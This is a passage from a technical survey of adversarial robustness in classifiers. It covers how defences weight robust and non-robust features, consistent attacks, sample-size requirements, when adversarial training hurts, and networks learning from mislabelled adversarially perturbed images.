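|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
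| 0% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 10.5% |

Removing part of the non-robust weight lowers robust error, but removing all of it discards too much information about the label. The best boundary therefore keeps some of that weight, as in the Gaussian example with unequal variances.

In their experiment, Tanner and colleagues compared a uniform defence with one that favoured the robust block and one that favoured the non-robust block. The three defences led to different errors even at large α. The more training protected the non-robust features, the higher the standard error and the lower the boundary error. They also proved that small shifts of protection to the non-robust block, starting from a uniform or similar defence, have the same effects. The paper prints this proposition with the opposite sign, as if the shift were to the robust block, but the surrounding text, the experiment and the weight formula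 above all support the version given here.

Robust error did not always fall when the defence moved towards the non-robust features. It cannot fall if the test attack is very weak, because robust error is then almost equal to standard error. Tanner and colleagues found a similar pattern when the variances followed a power law, with the i-th coordinate's variance proportional to i^(−1.5). Adversarial training with a uniform defence lowered boundary error and raised standard error, and its effect on robust error depended on the case.

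They conclude that a uniform defence is a good default, since it already concentrates on the features that need protection. The weight formula also shows that a defence with Δ proportional to ψ achieves nothing when data are plentiful, because every weight shrinks by the same factor, as it does with one block.

### Free and costly directions

Protecting the non-robust block reduced accuracy because that block carried information about the label. If a direction carries no such information, training can protect it without losing accuracy.

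Suppose that the true vector is (1, 0), both coordinates have the same variance, and training on limited data has produced w = (1, 0.5). The standard error is 14.8%. If the attacker can change only the second coordinate, adversarial training against that attack shrinks the second weight. As that weight goes to zero, the attack stops working and the standard error falls to zero. If the attacker can change only the first coordinate, adversarial training shrinks the first weight, which turns the boundary further away from the true one.

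Tanner and colleagues made the same argument for any attack direction by splitting the direction into a part along w₀ and a part orthogonal to w₀. Training can remove the component of w along the orthogonal part without harming the alignment of w with w₀. The classifier needs its component along w₀ to be accurate, so the vulnerability from that component is unavoidable. The argument assumes that the features have equal variances. When they don't, removing a low-variance feature with a nonzero true weight can reduce accuracy, as in the two-block example.

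They tested this with 100 training examples per dimension, using the same geometry for the attack and the defence. When the strongest attack directions were orthogonal to w₀ on average, a larger training budget reduced the boundary error to zero, so robust error equalled standard error. When the leading attack direction was aligned with w₀, robust error was lowest at one training budget and rose on either side of it. A strong defence is therefore safe against attacks along directions irrelevant to the task, but the budget needs tuning when the attacker targets relevant directions.

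An ordinary ℓ2 attack can perturb the input in any direction, including that of w₀. Even a perfectly aligned classifier is therefore vulnerable to it, as the last row of the alignment table shows.

### Why a tuned ℓ2 penalty is not the same

A penalty on ‖w‖₂² also shrinks stray weights, but it does not reproduce the full effect of adversarial training. Tanner and colleagues tested this with a single block of features. For each training budget, they chose the strength of the ℓ2 penalty that gave the lowest standard error. The curves for different budgets still differed. If the attack term had acted only as an extra ℓ2 penalty, this tuning would have compensated for it and the curves would have coincided.

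The difference arises because the attack term is inside the loss. An ℓ2 attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖₂, which gives more influence to examples that the classifier would otherwise get right with confidence and that would then barely affect the boundary. An ℓ2 penalty can change the length of w but cannot produce this shift.

For small budgets, Tanner and colleagues approximated the attack term by two penalties outside the loss. One is proportional to √(wᵀΣw) and the other to wᵀΣw, where Σ is now the matrix that describes the defence. Their strengths depend on the training examples that the classifier gets wrong under attack. Minimising this approximate loss gave similar learning curves, but the computation was less stable.

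The distinction matters only when data are limited. In the equations for large α, the ℓ2 penalty and a uniform defence both add a constant to the same denominator, so a sufficiently strong penalty turns the boundary exactly as the defence does. This agrees with Kumano's result that the right amount of weight decay gives the most robust boundary for two Gaussian classes. Matching a defence that differs between blocks would require a penalty that also differs between them.

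### Two image collections

Tanner and colleagues tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 photographs and on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They separated two CIFAR-10 classes using the 2,500 principal components with the highest variance, and odd-numbered FashionMNIST classes from even-numbered ones using 500 components. Principal components are uncorrelated and ordered by variance, so they resemble a Block Feature Model with one coordinate per block. They scored the robustness of each component, labelled those above a cutoff as robust, and then restricted the attack to either the robust components or the rest.

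| Undefended classifier | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| Attack on robust components only | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| Attack on non-robust components only | 26.45% | 5.95% |
| Attack on all components | 26.45% | 6.35% |

Nearly all the damage came from the non-robust components. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoff by hand so that these components would explain most of the boundary error. Still, the experiment shows that the components can be divided this way in both collections.

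They then trained with three defences: uniform, proportional to each component's variance, and inversely proportional to it. They report that the uniform and inverse defences worked better than the proportional one. On CIFAR-10, standard error fell from 22.25% without a defence to 19.5% with the uniform defence and 19.65% with the inverse one, but only to 22.1% with the proportional one. The weak effect of the proportional defence fits the weight formula. The improvement from the other two does not fit the theory for unlimited data, under which protecting non-robust features increases standard error. The improvement is probably due to limited data. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of the two classes, or four per component, so shrinking poorly estimated weights can still improve accuracy. On FashionMNIST, standard error stayed between 3.9% and 4.0% whatever the defence.

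### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

In the alignment table, a classifier identical to the true rule has a robust error of 15.9%. All of this error comes from inputs that the attacker moves across the true boundary, so the classifier is still following the true rule when its prediction changes. To exclude such cases, *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) defines an attack as consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score w₀·x unchanged. The perturbation must then be orthogonal to w₀.

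This is stricter than keeping the true label, since an input can move closer to the true boundary without crossing it. The consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on a classifier's vulnerability to attacks that preserve the label, and the usual robust error is an upper bound. Tanner and colleagues earlier defined an intermediate measure, in which the attacker can move an input up to the true boundary but no further.

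A consistent attack on x exists exactly when

|w·x| ≤ ε · min ‖w − νw₀‖∗,

where the minimum runs over all numbers ν. Compared with an unrestricted attack, the dual norm of w gives way to the distance from w to the line through w₀, measured in that norm. For ℓ2 attacks this distance is ‖w‖₂ times the sine of the angle between w and w₀. With a cosine of 0.9 the sine is 0.44, so a consistent attacker needs 2.3 times the budget to reach the same inputs.

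This reverses the relation between alignment and boundary error. In the example with K = 0.2, as the cosine goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1, the ordinary boundary error rises from 8.3% to 9.2% to 15.9%, while the consistent boundary error falls from 7.1% to 3.7% to zero. By the consistent measure, a better estimate of the true vector makes the classifier both more accurate and less vulnerable. This measure excludes the unavoidable vulnerability along w₀ and counts only the errors of estimation.

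More training data therefore helps more against consistent attacks. In the calculations of Vilucchio and colleagues, the two robust errors started at the same value when α was small, and the consistent one fell faster as α grew. The consistent error does not reach zero at any finite α in their setting, because even the best estimator has some misalignment. They note that this can change if the true weights are sparse or take only a few discrete values, since enough data may then allow exact recovery.

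The effect of dimension depends on how the attacker's budget scales. Suppose that inputs have a typical length of 1, the cosine between w and w₀ is 0.5, and an ℓ2 attacker has a budget of 0.1. A consistent attack then exists for 22% of inputs in 10 dimensions, 61% in 100 and 99% in 1,000. The share grows because the budget stays fixed while the typical distance from an input to the boundary shrinks like 1/√d. Vilucchio and colleagues let the ℓ2 budget shrink at the same rate to keep the problem from becoming trivial.

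They also compared ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with budgets that gave the perturbations the same maximum Euclidean length. The ℓ2 attacks caused more errors. An ℓ∞ attacker has to change every coordinate by the same amount to use the full length, while an ℓ2 attacker can make larger changes to the coordinates with large weights. For weights that look like Gaussian noise, the ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by √(2/π), or about 80%, of the shift from the ℓ2 attack.

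When variances differ across directions, it matters where the estimation error lies. Vilucchio and colleagues compared classifiers that had the same cosine to w₀ but stray weights on different coordinates. The classifiers were more vulnerable when those weights were on low-variance directions than when they were on high-variance ones. This is the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described, measured here with attacks that cannot change the true score.

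A statistician usually can't improve the alignment directly, so Vilucchio and colleagues suggest penalising ‖w‖∗, the dual of the attack norm, during training. Against ℓ∞ attacks, for example, the penalty is on ‖w‖₁. The distance from w to the line through w₀ is at most ‖w‖∗, so keeping ‖w‖∗ small limits that distance. They cite several theoretical papers that recommend the same penalty, including one by Vilucchio and others that derives the proportional limit of adversarial training for general attack norms. The bound alone is a weak argument for the penalty, which helps only if it changes the direction of w, shrinking ‖w‖∗ more than the scores.

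Vilucchio and colleagues also studied classifiers with more features than the task requires. In their latent variable model, d hidden variables determine the label, and the classifier sees p noisy features computed from them. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables. If p exceeds d, some combinations of features contain only noise, and the attacker cannot influence them. Weight on these combinations makes the score vary more without making the attack stronger, so fewer inputs are open to a consistent attack. But it also adds noise to the prediction and can increase standard error. They found that extra features could reduce overall robust error while making particular groups of inputs more vulnerable, and that the direction of the effect depended on the error measure and the ratio of p to n.

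## Few samples in many dimensions: when adversarial training hurts

When there are few examples relative to the dimension, a linear classifier can still be accurate, but small estimation errors in thousands of weights can ruin its robustness. Adversarial training does not always fix this, and against some attacks it increases robust error.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples that accuracy and robustness require. Their data come from two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ and variance σ² in every coordinate. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The classifier's weight vector is again the average of yx over the n training examples. They proved three bounds:

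- If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single example gives a standard error of at most 1% with high probability.
- Under the same kind of condition on σ, one example also gives a robust error of at most 1% against ℓ∞ attacks with ε ≤ ¼d^(−1/4). For larger budgets up to ε = ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough.
- If σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and the coordinates of θ are themselves random draws from a standard Gaussian, a constant times ε²√d/ln d examples are too few for any learning algorithm. The expected robust error is then at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically a coin toss.

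For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness grows as √d, up to a logarithmic factor, while one example is enough for accuracy.

The averaged weight vector equals θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. On a new input, the estimation errors in different coordinates mostly cancel because they raise or lower the score at random. When the noise in the weights is larger than θ, the score has mean about d and standard deviation about σ²√(d/n). Even with n = 1, the classifier is accurate if σ² is small enough compared with √d.

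In the drop of ε‖w‖₁ that an ℓ∞ attack causes, nothing cancels. The noise alone makes this drop about 0.8εσd/√n. It equals the mean score when

n ≈ 0.64ε²σ²,

and with fewer examples the attack succeeds on most inputs. Since σ² is proportional to √d, this gives the ε²√d of the theorems.

For example, suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 6.5, and ε = 0.25. The Gaussian error formula then gives these typical errors.

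| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 42% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 7% |
| 6 | below 0.001% | 0.9% |

Six examples is a small requirement, but it grows with d. If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), the number of examples at which half the attacked inputs are misclassified rises from about 1.7 at d = 10,000 to about 170 at d = 100 million. One example still gives an error of about 1% on unattacked inputs.

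The theorems are much looser than this calculation. With their explicit constants, the upper bound requires 400 examples at d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, and σ of at most 0.31. At σ = 6.5, the lower bound rules out only training sets of fewer than 0.04 examples, so it excludes nothing. If σ keeps the same ratio to d^(1/4), the lower bound begins to exclude a single example at about 27 million dimensions. The theorems establish how the required number of examples grows with dimension, but they give little information about any particular dataset.

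The lower bound applies to nonlinear classifiers too, because its proof uses only the information about θ in the training data. Given the data, the best guess for θ is the average of yx multiplied by n/(σ² + n). If every coordinate of this guess is at most ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the guess from each positive input and add it to each negative one. Given only the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution. The logarithm appears because ε must be at least as large as the largest of the guess's d random coordinates, which is about √(2 ln d) times their typical size.

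This differs from the trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues, which more data cannot remove. In the example above, the true weight vector θ has almost no standard or robust error. Prior knowledge about θ can therefore replace data, and so can knowledge about the form of the inputs. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs with coordinates of ±1, where linear classifiers again need about √d training examples, up to a logarithmic factor, for any ε they can withstand. Rounding the inputs first, as in Nakkiran's example, reduces this to one training example for any ε below 1.

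Their experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training images even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47%, while its standard accuracy was about 87%. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits needed for robustness but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to binary.

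### Attacks aimed at the signal

Two common remedies for high robust error are more data and adversarial training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that adversarial training can instead increase robust error when there are few examples.

In the model used by Clarysse and colleagues, the first coordinate of an input equals yr/2 and the other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise with variance σ². The labels contain no errors, and the true boundary is x₁ = 0. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by at most ε < r/2. Such an attack never moves an input across the true boundary, but it puts the entire perturbation on the one coordinate that carries information about the label. They call such attacks directed.

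Suppose there are fewer than d − 1 training examples. The noise coordinates alone then separate the training set, because a hyperplane can fit any labelling of so few points. Let v be the unit vector that does this with the largest margin, and call that margin γ. For d much larger than n, γ is roughly σ√(d/n). A weight vector with signal weight a and noise weights bv has a worst-case margin of

a(r/2 − ε_train) + bγ.

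Among vectors of length 1, this is largest when a and b are in the ratio of r/2 − ε_train to γ. Gradient descent tends to this robust max-margin direction, so a larger training budget means less weight on the signal and more on noise. On new inputs the noise coordinates have nothing to do with the label, and the robust error is

Φ(−(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test)/(σγ)).

It increases with the training budget, whatever the test budget is.

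The attack shifts every training input towards the true boundary. The inputs stay as far apart as before in the noise directions, so the hyperplane with the largest margin tilts towards those directions. The next table gives approximate errors at a test budget of 4.5 for r = 12, σ = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 50, where γ is about 4.4.

| Training budget | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0% | 2% |
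| 1.5 | 0% | 6% |
| 3 | below 0.01% | 15% |
| 4.5 | 2% | 30% |
| 5.5 | 25% | 43% |

Matching the training budget to the test budget, which is the usual advice, raises robust error from 2% to 30%. Most of this is boundary error. When the signal weight is smaller, the score and the amount by which the attack lowers it shrink in the same proportion, while the noise in the score grows.

As data become scarcer relative to the number of dimensions, the gap in robust error between adversarial and ordinary training rises and then falls. With 10,000 coordinates and the same 50 examples, ordinary training already relies so heavily on noise that its robust error is 26%, and adversarial training raises it to 44%. Clarysse and colleagues found the same rise and fall in simulations. With more than about two examples per dimension, the noise coordinates are very unlikely to separate the training set. The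 best noise weights are then zero at any training budget below r/2, and both methods find the true boundary, so in this linear model extra data remove the harm of adversarial training but give it no advantage over ordinary training.

The direction of the attack matters as much as the number of examples. Adversarial training against an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 4.5 converges to the same max-margin classifier as standard training, so both have a robust error of about 27% under that attack. Clarysse and colleagues extended their theorem to ℓ1 attacks, which do the most damage by putting the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight.

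### Birds in bad light

In the 2023 version of the paper, Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in photographs. They built a version of the Waterbirds dataset by pasting cutouts of water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds, at 256×256 pixels. The classifiers were neural networks pretrained on a large image collection. One attack brightened or darkened the bird by up to 0.3 and left the background unchanged. To find the worst brightness level, they searched 65 levels at test time and 33 during training.

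With 20 training images, robust error rose as the training budget grew. The share of test images on which the attack could change the prediction fell slightly, but standard error rose by more. With larger training sets, adversarial training gave a lower robust error than ordinary training. Ordinary training had a standard error below 10% even with the smallest training sets, so the failure at small sizes is not due to the classifier learning nothing.

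A second attack applied motion blur to the bird, with filters of up to 15 pixels. Adversarial training slightly raised robust error with 20 images and lowered it with 50. Early stopping and other standard forms of regularisation did not remove the effect. Against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training helped even with few images, so the experiments support a warning only about attacks that hide the object itself when just a few dozen examples are available.

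### Fitting wrong labels without harm

In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, the trained classifier fits every training example partly by memorising its noise. Fitting the data exactly, called interpolation, is not necessarily harmful, even if some of the labels are wrong.

Chen, Cao and Gu (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied classes with means μ and −μ, independent noise of roughly unit variance in each coordinate, and a small share η of wrong labels. They trained a linear classifier by gradient descent on the adversarial loss for an ℓp attack. For p ≥ 2 and unlimited training time, they bounded its robust error by

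η + exp(−C[(‖μ‖₂² − 4ε‖μ‖_q)/((C′ + ε)√d) − ε·d^(1/q − 1/2)]²),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and C and C′ are constants. The bound is informative when the expression in square brackets is large and positive. If ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than d^(1/4) and the attack is weak enough, both standard and robust error approach η. No classifier can do much better, because the test labels contain the same share of mistakes.

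The theorem requires the dimension to be much larger than both n² and n‖μ‖₂², ε to be smaller than the largest margin on the training set, and ‖μ‖₂² to be much larger than ε‖μ‖_q. It covers every finite p, but not ℓ∞ attacks.

The condition on n² suggests why wrong labels do so little damage. The noise vectors of any two training inputs have length about √d and are nearly perpendicular, so adding a small multiple of a mislabelled input to w changes that input's own score about √d times as much as the score of any other training input. If d is much larger than n², the combined effect of n such corrections on other inputs' scores stays small. Under ℓ2 attacks, training then gives nearly equal weight to all examples, and w is close to the average of yx. Wrong labels only multiply the signal in this average by 1 − 2η, so the signal shrinks by 20% if one label in ten is wrong.

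### Interpolation that hurts without any noise

In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) reached a less favourable result for data whose labels are all correct. Their inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and the label is the sign of the first coordinate. They trained logistic regression against ℓ∞ attacks, with and without an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. As the penalty goes to zero, the classifier approaches the robust max-margin direction.

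With 1,000 examples, 8,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, a moderate penalty gave lower standard and robust error than the max-margin direction. Weakening the penalty kept making the classifier worse long after it classified every training input correctly under attack. Stopping gradient descent early had much the same benefit as the penalty.

The attack itself could create label noise, since a shift of 0.1 can carry about 8% of these inputs across the true boundary. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with consistent attacks, which cannot change the first coordinate, and got almost the same results. They also derived exact limits for both errors as d and n grow in proportion, and these limits confirm that the penalty helps.

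Their explanation is supported by simulations but not proved. Among 1,000 inputs, the nearest typically lies only about 0.001 from the true boundary, so the true weight vector's smallest margin is tiny. A classifier can enlarge the smallest margin by spreading some weight over thousands of irrelevant coordinates, but this increases ‖w‖₁ and makes ℓ∞ attacks stronger. A substantial penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the logistic loss nearly linear, so training increases the average margin instead. The true weight vector has a large average margin, so this objective favours sparse weights like the true ones.

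Flipping some training labels can even lower the unpenalised classifier's robust error, because the training set is then no longer robustly separable, so there is no max-margin direction for the classifier to approach. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend this, because using the best penalty always gave a lower robust error than flipping labels.

### Spikes around the training points

A flat boundary limits how a classifier can fit a wrong label. A model without that restriction can be very accurate almost everywhere and still reproduce each noisy training value in a tiny spike around its input. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculated how much such spikes increase a model's error under attack. In their setting, each response is a smooth function of the input plus noise, the inputs are spread over a d-dimensional cube,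 and an attacker may move a test input by up to r.

Without an attack, interpolation costs nothing in the rate at which the error falls with n, because test inputs almost never land on a spike. An attacker can move them there. If exact interpolation is required and few training points lie within reach of a typical input, the best possible worst-case squared error is of order

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + nr^d,

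where β measures the smoothness of the true function. Only the last term comes from interpolation. It is proportional to the expected number of training points within the attacker's reach.

With one input coordinate, β = 1 and a million examples, the best unrestricted method loses no more than a constant factor until r is around 0.01. Exact interpolation stays within a constant factor only until r is around 10⁻¹⁰. Once nr^d is no longer small, the error of any interpolating method stops shrinking, and it grows with more data at the same r. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Missing every training response by a constant times √(ln n) is enough to restore the best rate.

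In one simulation with 80 examples and a single input coordinate, an ordinary smoothing method had a median error of 0.072 without an attack and 0.158 under an attack with r = 0.05. The median error of an interpolating method rose from 0.093 to 0.827. On average, two training points lay within reach of each test input.

The spikes have a counterpart in classification. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* that a classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible error on unperturbed inputs by at least half the probability that its prediction changes somewhere within distance r of an input. If a flexible classifier surrounds each mislabelled training point with a small island of the wrong class, every input within r of an island adds to this lower bound, however small the islands are.

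### The assumptions behind the disagreement

| Work | Dimension and sample size | Errors in the training data | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | n at most of order √d | none | ℓ∞, a fixed fraction of the class mean |
| Clarysse and colleagues | n below d − 1 | none | only along the signal |
| Chen and colleagues | d much larger than n² | a few wrong labels | ℓp with finite p, small compared with the class mean |
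| Donhauser and colleagues | d/n fixed | none | ℓ∞, cannot change the true score |
| Peng and Yang | d fixed, n growing | noisy responses | any ℓp |

The favourable result of Chen and colleagues and the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues assume different attack budgets. Suppose that every coordinate of the class mean has size m and the noise has variance 1. For large p, the bound of Chen and colleagues is useful only if the budget ε is below a constant times m², so the attack can cancel only a fraction of the mean proportional to m. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, m is of order d^(−1/4) once the noise is rescaled to variance 1. They also found that one example is enough when the attack can cancel a fraction of that order. Their lower bound of √d examples applies when the attack can cancel a fraction of the mean that does not shrink as d grows.

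The settings studied by Chen and colleagues and by Donhauser and colleagues differ in how the inputs lie around the boundary. In the first, the two classes have well-separated means and d is much larger than n², so no training input is much harder to fit than the others, and maximising the smallest margin is almost the same as maximising the average margin. In the second, the inputs form a single cloud and d/n is fixed, so the few inputs next to the boundary determine the max-margin direction. A penalty or early stopping reduces their influence.

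Peng and Yang's result requires noisy responses, since a model that interpolates exact values need not form spikes. It also depends on a low dimension. They conclude that neural networks that interpolate cannot be optimally robust, but they also note that interpolation is less harmful in higher dimensions, and the term nr^d is negligible for small r when d is in the hundreds. With 60,000 images of 784 pixels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, an attacked image could reach about 10⁻²³¹ training images on average if the images were spread evenly over the cube. Real images lie much closer together, so spikes may still matter for them, but the theorem does not show how much.

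## Learning from mislabelled adversarial examples

Chen and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can tolerate a small share of wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained neural networks on images that were almost all mislabelled, and the networks still classified ordinary test images far better than chance. Each training image contained a small adversarial perturbation towards the class on its label, and the networks learned from these perturbations.

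Researchers call this procedure perturbation learning. It tests whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the classes or only exploit faults in one particular classifier. Unlike adversarial training, it does not aim to make a classifier robust.

### Two mislabelled training sets

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then chose a target class for each training image and used projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, that made the network predict the target. They added the perturbed image to a new training set with the target class as its label. A person would see, for example, a normal picture of a dog labelled "cat". They did the same with restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects, allowing perturbations of length up to 3.

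In one version of the new training set, the target class was random. In the other, every image of a class had the next class in the list as its target and label. New networks trained on these sets had the following accuracy on unmodified, correctly labelled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
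| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% and 11%. The networks also did well on a newer CIFAR-10 test set, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

Fixed targets are the harder case because the images' visible content is misleading. If every dog picture in the training set is labelled "frog", a network that learns from shapes will classify real dogs as frogs. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with fixed targets gave 43.7% of test images the correct label and 16.2% the shifted one (such as "frog" for a dog), so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content.

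As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations from an adversarially trained network instead. With fixed targets, the new network labelled only 5.8% of test images correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. With random targets, it labelled 25.2% correctly.

They concluded that ordinary classifiers rely on non-robust features that are useful for classifying new images, and that standard attacks work by flipping those features. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both networks learned similar features from similar data. To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. The designs that learned more from it were easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

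### A training set with mostly robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10, from which they tried to remove the non-robust features. They treated the activations of an adversarially trained network's second-to-last layer as its features. For each training image x, they changed a randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activations as x, then gave it the label of x. Features that the robust network does not use should then come mostly from the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label.

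The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images under ℓ2 attacks. The control set in the last row used the activations of an ordinary network.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original set | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original set | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
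| Ordinary training, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified set produced a somewhat robust network, though one far less robust than a network trained adversarially. Stronger attacks lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Let u be the unit weight vector of a robust linear classifier. To match its score on x, we move the random input along u until its dot product with u equals u·x. The components orthogonal to u still come from the random input and carry no information about the label. With unlimited data, ordinary training on the new inputs therefore gives those components zero weight and recovers the robust boundary.

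The experiment shows that a network's vulnerability depends on its training data as well as the training method. It does not make adversarial training unnecessary, because it used an adversarially trained network to select the features.

### Why it works in a linear classifier

The following worked example is the author's own. Suppose a linear classifier has the weight vector w, the average of yx over n training inputs, and let u = w/‖w‖₂. An ℓ2 attacker gives each input a random target t of +1 or −1 and adds the perturbation tεu, which moves the score towards the target as far as the budget allows. A new classifier then averages label times input over the perturbed data. Since t² = 1, its weight vector is

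average of t(x + tεu) = (average of tx) + εu.

The random signs make the images largely cancel. If each of the d coordinates has variance 1, the average of tx has length about √(d/n). The perturbations don't cancel, because each one multiplied by its label is the same vector εu.

With n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and ε = 1, the leftover from the images has length 0.32 and the perturbations' contribution has length 1. The two are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the new weight vector and the old one is about 1/√1.1, or 0.95, even though each perturbation is only 3% as long as a typical input. In general the cosine is about 1/√(1 + 1/(αε²)), where α = n/d, so more examples per dimension can make up for smaller perturbations.

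The new classifier copies the old one whether or not the old one was accurate. If w were pure noise, the copy would contain the same noise and would do no better than chance on test data. The high test accuracy in the experiments is therefore evidence that the perturbations point in useful directions.

Fixed targets give a different result. With two classes, every target is t = −y, and the new weight vector is

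−w + εu = (ε − ‖w‖₂)u.

Here ‖w‖₂ is the average signed distance y(u·x) of the training inputs from the boundary. If ε is larger than this average, the new classifier makes the same predictions as the old one, although every training label was wrong. If ε is smaller, the new classifier reverses every prediction. By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, ε > ‖w‖₂ is also the condition for u·x to be a non-robust feature on the training data, up to scaling.

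Under an ℓ∞ attack, the same calculation applies to each coordinate separately, and the new weight on coordinate j is sign(w_j)(ε − |w_j|). Weights therefore change sign on robust coordinates but not on non-robust ones. In the example from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, averaging gives each weak feature a weight of 0.03 and the reliable feature a weight of 0.9. Training on fixed targets leaves the weak features' weights at 0.03 but changes the reliable feature's weight to −0.84. The reliable feature now counts against the correct class, but the weak features together outweigh it, and the standard accuracy with unlimited data is 99.7%.

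### A proof for networks with one hidden layer

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. The hidden units are leaky rectified linear units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. The result is for training with infinitesimal steps over infinite time, using a logistic or exponential loss.

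The proof starts from a 2023 theorem by Frei and colleagues. If the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, such a network ends up with a linear decision boundary whose weight vector w is a sum of the vectors yx with positive coefficients. When all inputs have the same length, the largest coefficient is at most 3/γ² times the smallest, so the network behaves much like the averaging classifier.

Kumano and colleagues attacked this boundary with ℓ2 perturbations and trained a second network on the perturbed inputs x_i with their target labels t_i. If the perturbed inputs are also nearly orthogonal, the second network's boundary is linear too. It consists of the points z where

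(Σ c_i t_i (x_i·z)) / (Σ c_i) + ε(w·z)/‖w‖₂ = 0,

with positive coefficients c_i. The first term is the effect of the mislabelled images and the second is a copy of the original boundary. With equal coefficients, this is exactly the weight vector of the worked example.

The size of each term depends on the test input z. Suppose all inputs have length about √d, the targets are random, and ε is as large as the theorem permits. If z is weakly correlated with all the training inputs, the mislabelling term is at most of order d/n, while the copy is of order d/√n. The copy is larger by a factor of order √n, so with enough examples the second network agrees with the first.

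The exceptions are inputs that correlate strongly with a few training inputs and weakly with the rest, such as a training image or the sum of three training images. For these inputs, both terms are of order d/n, so a single image's wrong label can decide the prediction. Kumano and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because test sets rarely contain near-copies of training images.

The theorem also assumes that the training examples' contributions to the original score w·z do not largely cancel. For fixed targets, Kumano and colleagues proved only that the two terms grow at the same rate, so either could be larger. The experiments with misleading visible features therefore have weaker theoretical support than those with random targets.

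The near-orthogonality condition is very strict. For 1,000 inputs of equal length and γ = 0.5, no two may have a cosine above about 0.00004. Independent Gaussian inputs would need more than ten billion coordinates to meet it. The condition also limits the perturbation's length to order √(d/n), which is of order 1/√n times an input's length. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that attacks in practice are much larger. The effect does not depend on near-orthogonality, since it also appears in the worked example, which has ten times as many inputs as dimensions.

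### Perturbations on random noise

Kumano and colleagues then replaced the natural images with uniform random noise and added the perturbations to that. The new network therefore can't be learning from something in the background, such as a horse behind the frog in an image labelled "horse". The theory is also stronger for noise images. With enough dimensions and at least as many noise images as original training examples, the new and original networks agree on any given input with a probability of at least 99.99%, unless that input lies very close to the original boundary.

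In a simulation with artificial data in 10,000 dimensions, a network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images classified 99% of the original examples correctly, although it was not trained on any of them. With 100 noise images the accuracy was 65%, and without perturbations it was about 50%. The theorem does not cover the 99% result, because it requires the dimension d to exceed the square of the number of noise images.

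On real data, noise worked less well. Networks trained on noise images with ℓ2 perturbations reached 28% accuracy on MNIST and 30% on FashionMNIST, but only 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance. Adding the perturbations to natural images instead, with random targets, raised accuracy to 93%, 55% and 77%, respectively. Even perturbations of a few pixels gave 55% on CIFAR-10.

### Wide networks and any data distribution

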